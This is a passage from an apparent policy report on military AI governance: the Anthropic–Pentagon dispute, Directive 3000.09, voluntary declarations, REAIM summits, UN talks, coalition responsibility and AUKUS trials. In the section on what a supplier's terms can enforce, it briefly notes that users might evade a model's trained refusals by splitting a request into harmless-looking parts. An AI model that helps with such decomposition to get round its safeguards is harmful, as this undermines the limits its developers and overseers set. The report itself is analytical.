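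Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the government had relied on two different laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the designation. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version while it considered the case.

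These were provisional rulings about the penalty. Neither gave Anthropic a right to sell to the Pentagon on its own terms, and Lin's order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. The June memorandum then turned a version of the Pentagon's demand into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

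Crowell & Moring sees this as a threat to any AI company that wants to limit how the government uses its products. The memorandum does not expressly forbid such limits in contracts, so a company might still negotiate them. But the government could treat an attempt to enforce them as a reason to end the contract.

### What a supplier's terms can enforce

A supplier's strongest power is to refuse a sale. After a sale, its power depends on where the software runs. If the military uses a model on the supplier's servers, the supplier can watch for forbidden uses and cut off access. If the military runs a copy on a closed, classified network, the supplier may not see what users ask of the model and may be unable to switch it off. The supplier could train the model to refuse certain requests, though users might disguise a request by dividing it into harmless-looking parts. It could also sue for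 breach of contract, but only if it learned of the breach.

The directive has no category of "fully autonomous" weapons. A drone that chooses its own targets while an operator holds a veto is autonomous under the directive, but a contract could treat it as only partly autonomous. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of an agreed meaning for the term as a critical gap in the Pentagon's plans for AI. A ban on fully autonomous weapons can also leave much military use of AI untouched. In Maven, Claude could help to propose targets in Iran without breaching such a ban, because people approved the attacks.

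OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. It published a clause that bars its software from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive requires human judgment, not necessarily control, so the Pentagon could argue that the clause prohibits very little. OpenAI maintained that the contract refers to the policies in force when it was signed, so a later, weaker directive would not loosen the clause.

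A company's limits also apply only to that company. The Pentagon can turn to a competitor, and many firms can write the small image program that a drone needs to recognise tanks. Companies can also change their policies even faster than governments, as Google did in February 2025 when it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Still, a refusal can delay a project and force a public argument about it. In this dispute, the refusal drew attention to a question about reliability that the Pentagon's reviewers would normally settle in private.

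### Britain and China

Britain sets out its policy in several documents. In one of them, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand.

In November 2024 the British Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a set of internal rules for all military AI. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer the more serious ones to more senior people. The rules cover software that only advises, so they would apply to a British version of Maven. Directive 3000.09 does not cover Maven, though other American policies on AI do.

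The British rules are less precise about weapons than the Pentagon's, whose definition lets an official determine whether a weapon needs a review. In 2017 British doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", which no weapon could do at the time. Ministers could therefore promise never to build autonomous weapons without ruling out weapons such as the Harpy. A House of Lords committee asked the government in December 2023 to adopt a working definition, and the government declined.

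Britain, unlike the United States, is a party to Additional Protocol I, which obliges it to review new weapons for lawfulness. A minister could withdraw JSP 936, but this obligation would remain unless Britain left the Protocol. American legal reviews rest on national policy, which the government can change by itself.

China is also a party to the Protocol, but it has published little about how it reviews weapons and nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09. Its public policy consists mainly of diplomatic papers. In 2021 it called on states to keep relevant weapons under human control, and in 2022 it drew its distinction between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" ones. None of these papers specifies which officer must approve a weapon or what tests must come first. In 2023 Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic listed Britain, China and the United States among the countries investing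 heavily in military AI and resisting a binding treaty.

### The case for and against acting alone

The clearest advantage of a national rule is that it can be adopted quickly. The Pentagon had a working directive in 2012, while the parties to the Convention have spent 13 years on the subject and have no binding text. No rival state could veto the directive or remove its requirements in last-minute negotiations. A national rule can also be more detailed, because its drafters know which officials, tests and procedures already exist. The Geneva text can only call for legal reviews, but the directive specifies which officials must see the results.

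A government can also enforce such a rule through its own chain of command. If a programme fails the review, senior officials can refuse to field the weapon without waiting for a foreign inspector to find the problem. However, the deputy secretary who can waive the review belongs to the same leadership that has promised to adopt autonomy quickly. Congress could provide an outside check, which is a good reason to put the review into law and require the Pentagon to report waivers to congressional committees.

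National rules are also fragile because they can change quickly. Trump ordered a new directive with one signature, and a later president could reverse it just as easily. Other governments therefore cannot rely on the current text when they plan. They may not know when it stops applying, because the Pentagon can keep its waivers and reviews secret.

Differences in definition add to the problem. The Harpy is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, was merely automated under Britain's 2017 doctrine, and is acceptable under China's definition. All three governments could say they keep their weapons under human control and mean quite different things. They have accepted a common definition in Geneva, which helps but does not oblige any of them to change their own rules.

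Critics also object that a national rule restricts one army but not its enemies. This objection applies only partly to Directive 3000.09. Armies have good reason to test drones so that they don't attack friendly troops, and to train operators to doubt false alarms, even if no other country adopts such rules. A rule that makes a weapon wait for human approval is different, because the delay could lose a battle against an enemy whose weapons do not wait. A government that had accepted such a rule alone would be under great pressure to drop it in a major war.

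## Voluntary declarations on responsible military AI

Since 2023, dozens of governments have endorsed declarations on the responsible use of military AI. The declarations are not legally binding, so a government can join without asking its parliament to ratify a treaty. They also cover more than autonomous weapons. Most apply to software, such as Maven, that only advises people and that a treaty on autonomous weapons might leave out.

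### How endorsement is meant to work

A few governments draft a declaration, others ask for changes, and those that can accept the result endorse it publicly. The endorsers then meet to compare how they test systems, train operators and review weapons. Supporters hope that armies will gradually adopt similar practices and that governments will hesitate to break a public promise.

Suppose a small air force that has endorsed such a declaration wants to buy a loitering munition that recognises vehicles. Its buyers can draw on the declaration for questions to ask the manufacturer, such as what the munition is designed to attack and whether anyone has tested it against civilian lorries. A working group puts them in touch with officers from other countries who have tested similar weapons. If the air force skips the tests and the munition hits a bus, journalists and other governments can cite the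 commitment it endorsed.

Skipping the tests harms the air force's reputation only if outsiders find out. Militaries usually keep test results secret, so the harm may be small. Sharing practices does not have this weakness, because a military can learn from a partner without publishing anything.

### The Political Declaration of 2023

The best-known of these declarations is the U.S. Department of State's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The United States released the first version in The Hague on 16 February 2023. No other government publicly endorsed it, according to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024). American diplomats negotiated changes, and on 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed a new version.

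Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) puts the number of endorsing states at 54 by March 2024. More than half were European, and the others included Japan, Singapore, Libya and the Dominican Republic. China and Russia stayed out, and Norway, India and Pakistan had not joined by then.

The November version has ten measures, which Steene and Jenks (2023), in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain one by one. Shawn Steene worked on the text at the Pentagon. Under the measures, states should:

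- A: ensure that their armed forces adopt and apply these principles
- B: take steps such as legal reviews to keep their use of AI lawful, and consider how AI could protect civilians better
- C: have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence" systems, including weapons
- D: take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias
- E: ensure that the relevant staff exercise "appropriate care"
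- F: use data, design methods and documentation that their own defence staff can understand and audit
- G: train the people who use a system, or approve its use, to understand its limits, make "context-informed judgments" and resist automation bias
- H: give each system explicit, well-defined uses and design it for them
- I: test systems rigorously throughout their lives, and monitor those that keep learning so that safety features do not degrade
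- J: add safeguards against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

None of these measures requires a person to approve a strike. Measure G, which covers training, comes closest to a rule on human control. It addresses a gap that contributed to the Patriot accidents of 2003, when crews did not know about errors that tests had already revealed. Without this training, the testing in measure I would not have helped much.

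Steene and Jenks expect operators who understand a system to be less inclined to trust it blindly. The evidence for this is mixed. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, people with a little knowledge of AI were the most willing to follow its advice, so a short course might make an operator more trusting. Measure G sets no minimum for the training and includes no provision for armies to check that it worked.

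The declaration's breadth also weakens it. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" include payroll and promotion software as well as weapons, and a rule that has to suit all of these can hardly specify how long an officer should spend on a target. Measure F requires transparency only towards a state's own defence staff, so it gives an allied government no right to information about an American battery, even if its aircraft fly nearby.

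### What changed between February and November

Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the twelve points of the February version.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control of all actions critical to decisions about their use | Not mentioned |
| Human judgment | Staff exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Staff exercise "appropriate care" |
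| Switching systems off | Designers build in the ability to deactivate a system | Deactivation is one example of a safeguard |
| Automation bias | Not mentioned | Training should reduce it |
| Audits | Methods are auditable | Methods are transparent and auditable |
| Exports | States discuss how to apply the practices to exports | Not mentioned |

Depp explains that the line on nuclear weapons was dropped because many prospective endorsers had no such weapons and felt that agreeing on limits to their use would legitimise them. He considers the loss understandable but serious. The November text still contains the pledge to keep discussing the practices, although Depp writes that the revision dropped it. The text does omit the reference to exports, which would have helped the air force buying a loitering munition by directing the seller's government to consider the same tests.

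The change to the wording on judgment attracted less attention. The version that other states endorsed omits "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central standard of Directive 3000.09. The measure on training still includes the phrase "context-informed judgments", and the preamble refers to a "responsible human chain of command and control". An endorsing state could follow every measure without deciding how much human judgment an attack requires.

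### The work stops

In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries for a first plenary meeting. The endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. A Pentagon official quoted in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) wanted to move from high-level principles to benchmarks, tests and metrics, so that states could demonstrate they were following the principles. Without such measures, nobody can check whether an endorser is complying.

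The United States has since suspended its work on the Declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (July 2026). Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026) had already described help for less experienced armies under the Declaration as work "previously done".

The Trump administration's general position on AI diplomacy may explain the suspension. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) rejected "centralized control and global governance over AI" and called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive". This reasoning does not fit the Declaration well, because American officials wrote it, it gave no international body any authority, and it left each government to apply the measures itself. In the same statement, the United States claimed to set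 the "global gold standard" for responsible military AI and offered to engage with other countries.

The suspension shows how easily such an arrangement can stall. A state leaving a treaty normally has to give notice, as the countries that left the mine treaty did, but the United States could simply stop convening the meetings. Much of the work depended on it as the organiser.

### Three summits

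The other main series of texts comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, which the Netherlands started. Governments, companies, academics and campaigners attend. Russia was not invited, because of its invasion of Ukraine. According to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, American officials wanted the Declaration to define irresponsible behaviour "in far more granular detail" than the summit texts did.

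| Summit and text | On the human role | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023, *Call to Action* | Human oversight of AI systems, bearing in mind people's limited time and capacity | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024, *Blueprint for Action* | Appropriate human involvement, including measures on judgment and control over the use of force | More than 60 | Yes | No |
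| A Coruña, February 2026, *Pathways to Action* | Advisory software should support human judgement, not replace it | 35 at the summit, 45 later | No | No |

The count of endorsers and the positions of the two powers in the first two rows come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, says China did not endorse the 2023 text either, but it seems to treat the documents from the first two summits as one.

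IET's *Global summit calls for responsible use of AI in the military* reports that governments in The Hague committed to using military AI in line with their "international legal obligations" and without undermining international security. This added little to their existing obligations, which helps to explain why the United States and China could both sign.

The Seoul text had 20 actions and restored a line on human control of nuclear weapons. Just Security reports that China refused to endorse the text mainly because of that line. The A Coruña text, seventeen months later, omitted the line again, but China still did not sign. RSIS thinks the omission was predictable because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. Neither of the two largest military powers endorsed the text without the line, so the states that did endorse it gained little visible benefit from dropping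 it.

*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) went further than the earlier summits on practical matters. It recommends that states keep audit trails, report incidents, test each system for defined uses, and give operators a structured period of training and familiarisation before they use a system in operations. When deciding how closely people should be involved, states should consider training and fatigue as well as the technology and the situation. Fatigue matters for a Patriot crew on a long watch, or for officers reviewing targets at the pace of the war with Iran, but the text sets no limit on shifts or on targets per reviewer.

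The sentence about supporting human judgement applies only to advisory software. For a munition that selects its own targets, the text requires only that human involvement be "appropriate". It also calls for legal reviews "consistent with applicable international legal obligations", so signing creates no duty to review weapons for a country that doesn't already have one. Turkey, which insisted in September that the Geneva report created no new obligations, endorsed this text.

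Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit signed the declaration there. RSIS counted 40 signatories by late February, and the list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45, including Norway, Pakistan and Ukraine. Finland is also on the list, but Poland and the three Baltic states are not. All five were leaving or had just left the Mine Ban Treaty. The absence of Poland and the Baltic states may reflect the same reluctance to accept limits while facing Russia, but the list does not include reasons.

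RSIS links the low number of signatories to worsening relations between the United States and Europe, as do Horowitz and Kahn. Governments unsure where they stand with Washington may avoid signing statements it has declined to sign. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that the United States and China attended with smaller delegations than in Seoul, and that China used the summit to present its idea of "human-centered" military AI. Kenya will host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

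On a smaller scale, the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) issued a joint statement in February 2025 on cooperation on AI in defence.

### The General Assembly takes up military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two summits, also brought the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every state, including Russia, has a vote. The *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirms that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. The vote was 159 to two, with five abstentions, according to the Dutch think tank HCSS. The Assembly addresses autonomous weapons in separate yearly resolutions.

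A second resolution followed in December 2025. The United States and Russia opposed it in the disarmament committee (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the resolution set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, open to all member states, the Red Cross, academics, campaigners and companies.

A Mexican proposal on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems was more divisive, passing the committee by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States among those against. Britain, France and the United States had already promised human control over their own nuclear decisions, so their opposition cannot be read simply as support for handing those decisions to machines.

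The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026 without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes proposals ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. India's ambassador said that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reports. India has long preferred discussion to new law, so agreement on this principle does little to settle how states should act on it.

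Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reminded delegates that human rights law already binds states in peace and war. Voluntary declarations can make responsible military AI look optional, although many of their measures restate duties governments already have.

Most states in Geneva wanted a permanent UN process, and many favoured a working group open to every member, according to Just Security. China supported the idea. Russia was willing to talk if all decisions required consensus, and it suggested the UN Disarmament Commission, which works that way. The United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on the Commission's agenda earlier in the year, so the Commission could meet only informally.

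Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, because they could block any result they disliked. The Review Conference in November showed the drawback of such a rule. That drawback may be acceptable for voluntary guidance, since states that want stricter guidance can still agree on it elsewhere.

In July many governments were waiting to learn what would happen to the Group of Experts before committing to another forum. They now know it will meet in 2027 and 2028. In October the UN was preparing a new initiative on military AI, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). A separate process would have a clear purpose if it covered advisory software, which the Geneva talks mostly exclude. If it also covered autonomous weapons, small delegations would have to attend two sets of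 meetings on the same subject.

### Whether endorsements change what armies do

A government would show the influence of these texts if it created a weapons review, rewrote its training or rejected a purchase because it had endorsed one of them. Matching policies are not enough to show influence, because they may predate the text. Steene and Jenks trace measure C to the reviews in Directive 3000.09 and measure D to existing Pentagon principles, which closely resemble NATO's, so the United States is following its own earlier rules when it follows these measures.

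Even when a state adopts rules after endorsing the Declaration, it is hard to establish that the Declaration caused them. Britain endorsed it in November 2023, and a year later its Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, internal rules for military AI that appear to put measures A and C into practice. But the ministry had already committed itself to responsible AI in 2022, so it might well have written the same rules anyway.

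Comparing endorsers with other states would not show whether endorsing changes behavior either, because governments that already test their systems carefully have the least to lose by endorsing. Depp similarly argues that talking only to those who agree "does little to change behavior". The most informative cases would be countries that had no policy on military AI before they endorsed, where researchers could ask officials what prompted their first policy.

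The update of Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered may soon test whether departing from the Declaration harms a state's reputation. If the new version dropped the senior reviews without replacing them, the United States would depart from measure C of its own Declaration. Other endorsers could object publicly, but they have lost the obvious place to do so because the American-led work is suspended.

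The effect on diplomacy is easier to trace. The two countries that hosted the first summits later sponsored the resolutions that led to the June exchanges. Russia, which was left out of the first summit, attended a UN meeting that the process helped produce a little over three years later.

### A first step or a substitute

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, called the Declaration "incredibly significant" in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* and thought it could be a practical path to binding rules. Armies that already keep audit trails and train operators to question software would find it much easier to accept a treaty that requires both. Kahn and Horowitz also argue that armies mainly want to learn how to use AI safely, and that the summits connect them with diplomats who tend to focus on restrictions.

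Defenders also hope that treaties will adopt the vocabulary of these texts. So far, the texts have borrowed at least as much wording from the treaty talks in Geneva as they have contributed. The factors listed in A Coruña for deciding on human involvement include the operational context and a system's "characteristics and capabilities", both of which the Group of Experts had already named in its 2019 principle. The Declaration's "responsible human chain of command and control" also follows wording from Geneva. The voluntary texts could still help a later treaty, because they have introduced these phrases to states outside the Convention and applied them to advisory software.

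Critics fear that governments use voluntary texts to put off binding ones, and there is some basis for this. Depp describes the Declaration as an attempt to set out the American approach of "responsible use" before new talks on autonomous weapons, while interest in a ban was growing. At the Review Conference in November 2026, the United States again preferred voluntary norms to immediate prohibitions.

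Suspending the Declaration did not make a treaty easier to negotiate, which suggests that the Declaration was not the main obstacle. The United States stopped work on the voluntary text but continued to resist binding rules, while Russia, which had endorsed neither the Declaration nor the summit texts, blocked the word "negotiate". A government can also endorse a voluntary text and still press for a treaty. Austria agreed to help chair the Declaration's working groups while leading the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, and later joined six other states in proposing that negotiations on a protocol begin in 2027.

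## Cooperation among allies on human control

Allied forces are starting to operate autonomous systems together. In October 2024 Australia, Britain and the United States, the members of the AUKUS defence pact, took remote control of each other's uncrewed craft. Operators in the United States steered systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay steered systems off the American coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence. In July 2025 an Australian patrol aircraft used the three countries' jointly developed software to analyse signals from the partners' sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines.

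If one ally supplies the sensor, another the software and a third the weapon, each country's rules cover only part of the attack. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, argues that NATO has made its members' machines work together without settling who must authorize their strikes. Germany and the United States could be on the same network, but Germany's 2021 coalition agreement rejected lethal weapons that operate entirely without human control, while US Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons under a flexible standard of human judgment.

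### When one ally's sensor feeds another's weapon

Suppose two states fight in a coalition. State A requires a person to approve each strike, and State B does not. A's drone films a road. Its software mistakes a lorry carrying drainpipes for a rocket launcher and sends the position to the coalition's network. Eleven seconds later, B's battery fires without anyone approving the shot and kills the lorry's driver.

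A state's rules bind only its own forces, so B's rule governs the decision to fire, and A's rule governs only what A's people and equipment may do. Whether A broke its rule depends on the wording. A rule that A's weapons fire only with human approval does not cover a camera, but a rule that A's forces take no part in unapproved strikes does, and the drone's crew may have broken it without knowing. Nobody has decided in advance who should answer for such a strike. Oktenli names three parties who plausibly could: the state that fired, the state whose sensor supplied the target, and the commander who configured the network.

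International law can also make A responsible for helping B. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual test in Article 16 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A is responsible only if B's strike was unlawful, A knew the circumstances, and the strike would also have been unlawful if A had carried it out. The lack of approval makes B's strike unlawful only if international law requires approval, because A's national rule does not bind B. The strike would also be unlawful if, for example, B had skipped a check it could easily have made.

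Knowledge is harder to prove. A probably knew nothing before the first mistake. But it could hardly claim ignorance if it kept sending the same data after its analysts found that B had hit eight lorries carrying pipes in a month and had refused to change its software or add a check. Lawyers disagree about whether knowledge is enough. The Commission's commentary requires the helper to intend to facilitate the unlawful act. On a strict reading, almost no ally would be responsible, since an ally like A wants B to hit rocket launchers, not lorries.

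The first article of the Geneva Conventions obliges states to "ensure respect" for the Conventions. The ICRC takes this to mean that a state must not help an ally that it expects to violate them, and must use its influence to prevent violations. The United States rejects such a broad duty to police other states' conduct.

If A is responsible for assisting B, it must stop the assistance and make reparation for the part of the harm its help caused. A may also have broken the law directly. If its officers helped to plan the attack, they had their own duty to take precautions, whatever B did.

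### How a coalition could settle it

A could impose a national caveat, a limit that a government places on how its forces are used in a coalition. Many governments did this in Afghanistan, often by restricting where their troops could fight. In air campaigns, some countries also post an officer at headquarters who holds a "red card" and can refuse a mission on the country's behalf. A could use a caveat to forbid its partners from passing its drone's data to weapons that fire without approval.

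However, a state needs good information to use its veto well. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, on a mission that relied heavily on American intelligence. The explosives inside blew up, and at least 70 civilians died. The Netherlands had the right to refuse the mission but had little independent information about who lived nearby.

Withdrawing a sensor can also put more civilians at risk. Suppose B mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for targets when it has A's camera and 4% when it has only its own radar. If A withdraws the camera, it avoids taking part in unapproved strikes but quadruples B's error rate. A would do better to keep supplying the data on condition that a person at B's battery checks each target.

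Common rules of engagement could set a minimum level of human control for the whole coalition. NATO's members agree on these rules by consensus for each operation, and each member may then apply stricter rules to its own forces, but not looser ones. The rules could require human approval for strikes on vehicles and allow automatic fire at incoming missiles. But every member has to agree, and some may accept only vague wording that they can interpret as permitting what they already do.

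Oktenli proposes that each state declare its requirements in machine-readable form and that the shared system apply the strictest one by default. The system would also record which requirement it applied, and allies would rehearse disagreements in exercises. In the example, A's data would carry a label requiring approval, and B's battery would not fire until someone approved.

This would have prevented the unapproved shot, but the strictest rule is not always obvious. A requires approval but might not limit the search area. A third ally might allow unapproved strikes, but only within one square kilometre. The system would have to apply both the approval requirement and the area limit. A's label must also stay attached if B's radar detects the same lorry and the software merges the two detections. Otherwise, B could bypass the lock by adding a little data of its own.

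Oktenli thinks a commander cannot resolve such conflicts because autonomous systems act faster than the commander can decide. That is true of each shot, but a commander can decide beforehand which sensors may trigger which weapons. Even if allies rejected the lock, the proposed record would help investigators of the lorry strike see whose data the battery used and which state's requirement it applied.

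### What allies have agreed so far

Allies have several arrangements that bear on human control, but few of them set a definite requirement.

| Arrangement | Human control | Who checks | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's principles | "Appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to switch off a misbehaving system | Each ally for its own forces, and project leaders for NATO's own systems | Current policy, but apparently no published certification standard |
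| AI Partnership for Defense | No common requirement | Nobody | Last announced meeting apparently in June 2025 |
| AUKUS trials | "Context-appropriate meaningful human control", in a British announcement | The three governments | Active, with the first joint equipment due from 2027 |
| British access to Ukrainian data | Not mentioned in the announcement of the deal | Ukraine controls access, and each army reviews its own weapons | Britain invited companies to apply in September |

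There is no public record of any of the four arrangements leading a government to reject or change a weapon because people had too little control over it. Armies may have done so in secret, but outsiders cannot credit the arrangements with unpublished results.

### NATO's principles and the missing standard

In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for military AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They apply to every kind of AI, including software that only advises people. Under these principles, armies should use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and "clear human responsibility". Governability includes a rule on human-machine interaction and also covers detecting unintended consequences.

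State A and State B could both satisfy these principles with different rules. A could decide that appropriate interaction means a person approves each strike, while B could decide that setting the weapon's limits beforehand is enough. The principles are a baseline, so A may be stricter, but they do not require B to follow A's rule when B uses A's data.

To be useful to a test centre, the principles have to become things that somebody can measure. For a munition that recognises vehicles, testers could turn three of them into trials:

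- Reliability: show the munition thousands of military and civilian vehicles in the conditions for which the army wants it, and count the mistakes.
- Governability: order it to abort at different points in its flight, with and without jamming, and record how often it obeys and how long it takes.
- Traceability: give investigators only the munition's records and ask them to reconstruct why it chose its target.

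Someone would still have to set a passing mark. An abort order that takes five seconds to work might be acceptable for a munition that circles for an hour, but not for one that dives four seconds after it finds a target.

NATO set up a board in 2022 to turn the principles into practical tools. NATO's *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022) describes a planned certification standard and periodic self-assessments by the people who lead NATO's own AI projects. Member states can choose whether to use the tools. The board must also avoid "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance", which is hard to reconcile with a certification standard that ought to stop some projects.

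The planned standard was a process standard, which normally covers how a team works rather than how well its product performs. A team could document its tests properly and still deliver software that makes too many mistakes. NATO (2023) expected to finish the standard by the end of that year but does not appear to have published it.

The revised strategy of July 2024 focuses on the tools and facilities needed for testing. NATO wants assessment templates, an alliance-wide testing system, and the use of test centres affiliated with DIANA, its programme for new defence technology. According to the strategy, allied facilities need to be able to determine whether an AI system is safe and follows the principles. The strategy does not require allies to test their weapons at these facilities or to abandon weapons that fail. In June 2026 NATO still presented both the original and the revised strategy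 as current.

A plan for NATO's eastern border could create more uses for these tools. TechRadar's *NATO wants thousands of AI drones guarding its borders* describes the Eastern Flank Deterrence Initiative, a network of sensors and drones that would use AI to track threats. Humans would make the final decision on targets, according to the headline of Executive Digest's *NATO prepara exército de drones com IA* (2026). This promise is firmer than anything in the six principles. It would be hard to keep if Russia jammed the links, because each ally would then have to either hold fire or let the drones continue on their own.

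### The AI Partnership for Defense

The Pentagon founded the AI Partnership for Defense in 2020 as a forum for like-minded countries, including non-NATO countries such as Japan and South Korea. Its 16 members exchange advice on matters such as AI ethics, data and training. They do not approve each other's weapons or promise to follow a common rule.

The Partnership held its first in-person meeting in October 2024, after years of virtual ones. The meeting was on responsible AI and included tabletop exercises, according to *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024), by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which hosts the group. The meeting was confidential, which may help officers admit failures they would not discuss in public. For example, an officer who hears that another army's reviewers missed half of the false targets in an exercise could change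 a training course at home without waiting for a diplomatic agreement. The confidentiality also prevents outsiders from learning whether anyone made such changes.

The next meeting, in June 2025, covered how to find uses for AI and put them into practice. The office's chief said the question was "how quickly, responsibly, collaboratively, and strategically" to adopt the tools (CDAO, 2025). This seems to be the latest meeting the office has announced. In 2025 the Pentagon moved the office from directly under the deputy secretary to its research and engineering branch. Some analysts feared the move would sideline the office's work, while one of the office's leaders said it helped them work faster (Federal News Network, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026). Neither the move nor the gap in announcements proves that the Partnership has ended.

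### AUKUS trials

AUKUS is best known for its plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. Its Pillar II covers other technology, including AI and autonomous systems. The partners first tested these systems together in Britain in April 2023. In a later trial, they attacked their own systems to find weaknesses, which a Pentagon official quoted by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command called "rigorous red teaming". Such tests could reveal, for example, that jamming stops a vehicle from responding to its operator, and designers could then correct the fault.

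In a 2024 trial in the United States, the partners ran AI programs in sequence to help detect targets, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2024). GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous AI enabled sensing systems* reports that the result went to an operations centre, where an "AI officer" verified the target and authorised an Australian drone to carry out a simulated strike. This arrangement would have satisfied State A, as long as the officer had enough time and some information besides the software's answer.

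The UK Government wrote in a press release that AUKUS develops and deploys such technology in a way that ensures "context-appropriate meaningful human control". The United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" in diplomacy. Its part in the programme is not necessarily a concession, because the wording is British and a description of a trial does not commit the Pentagon to use the same procedure in a war.

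The partners' aim of combining components from different countries makes common checks harder. The same Pentagon official told GPS World that the project allows any combination of the three countries' datasets, models, algorithms and platforms. If each country contributed two datasets, two models and two drones, there would be 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways to combine one of each. If each country reviewed only combinations of its own products, the three would examine 3 × 8 = 24 and leave the 192 that mix components from different countries unreviewed. The partners would have to test the combinations they intend to use and prevent the rest from firing.

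Communication is also difficult, particularly underwater, where radio signals do not travel far. In July 2025 the partners and Japan used sound to give tasks to a large undersea vehicle. Sound travels slowly and carries little data, so an operator could not rely on live video to check a target. The UK Government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) announces the first major joint project, which will develop shared payloads and supporting systems for underwater vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. If the partners use such vehicles to carry weapons, they will have to control them mainly through limits set before launch.

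The trials have continued under the Trump administration. The partners shared sensor data through a common command hub in Britain in March 2026 and tested undersea systems off Hawaii in July. Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) announced another exercise, in San Diego in October. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year’s successes* (2026) promised a common baseline for using autonomous equipment. That baseline would be a good place to specify when a vehicle must stop and wait for a person.

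Australia may want its own additional check. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II* recommends an independent review of high-risk systems within the Australian forces. The review would test these systems with poor communications, enemy interference and contacts that are hard to identify. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, says the pact has useful mechanisms for experiments but argues that people will judge the pact by whether it delivers. If delivery is the main measure of success, an official who delays a vehicle because operators cannot stop it will look like an obstacle.

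### Data from Ukraine

Ukraine has recorded an enormous number of real targets and needs foreign money and engineers. In March 2026 it announced that allies could use its battlefield data to train AI for drones, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). On 24 August it signed a partnership with Britain. The UK Government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* describes the partnership as the first to give another country access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training such AI.

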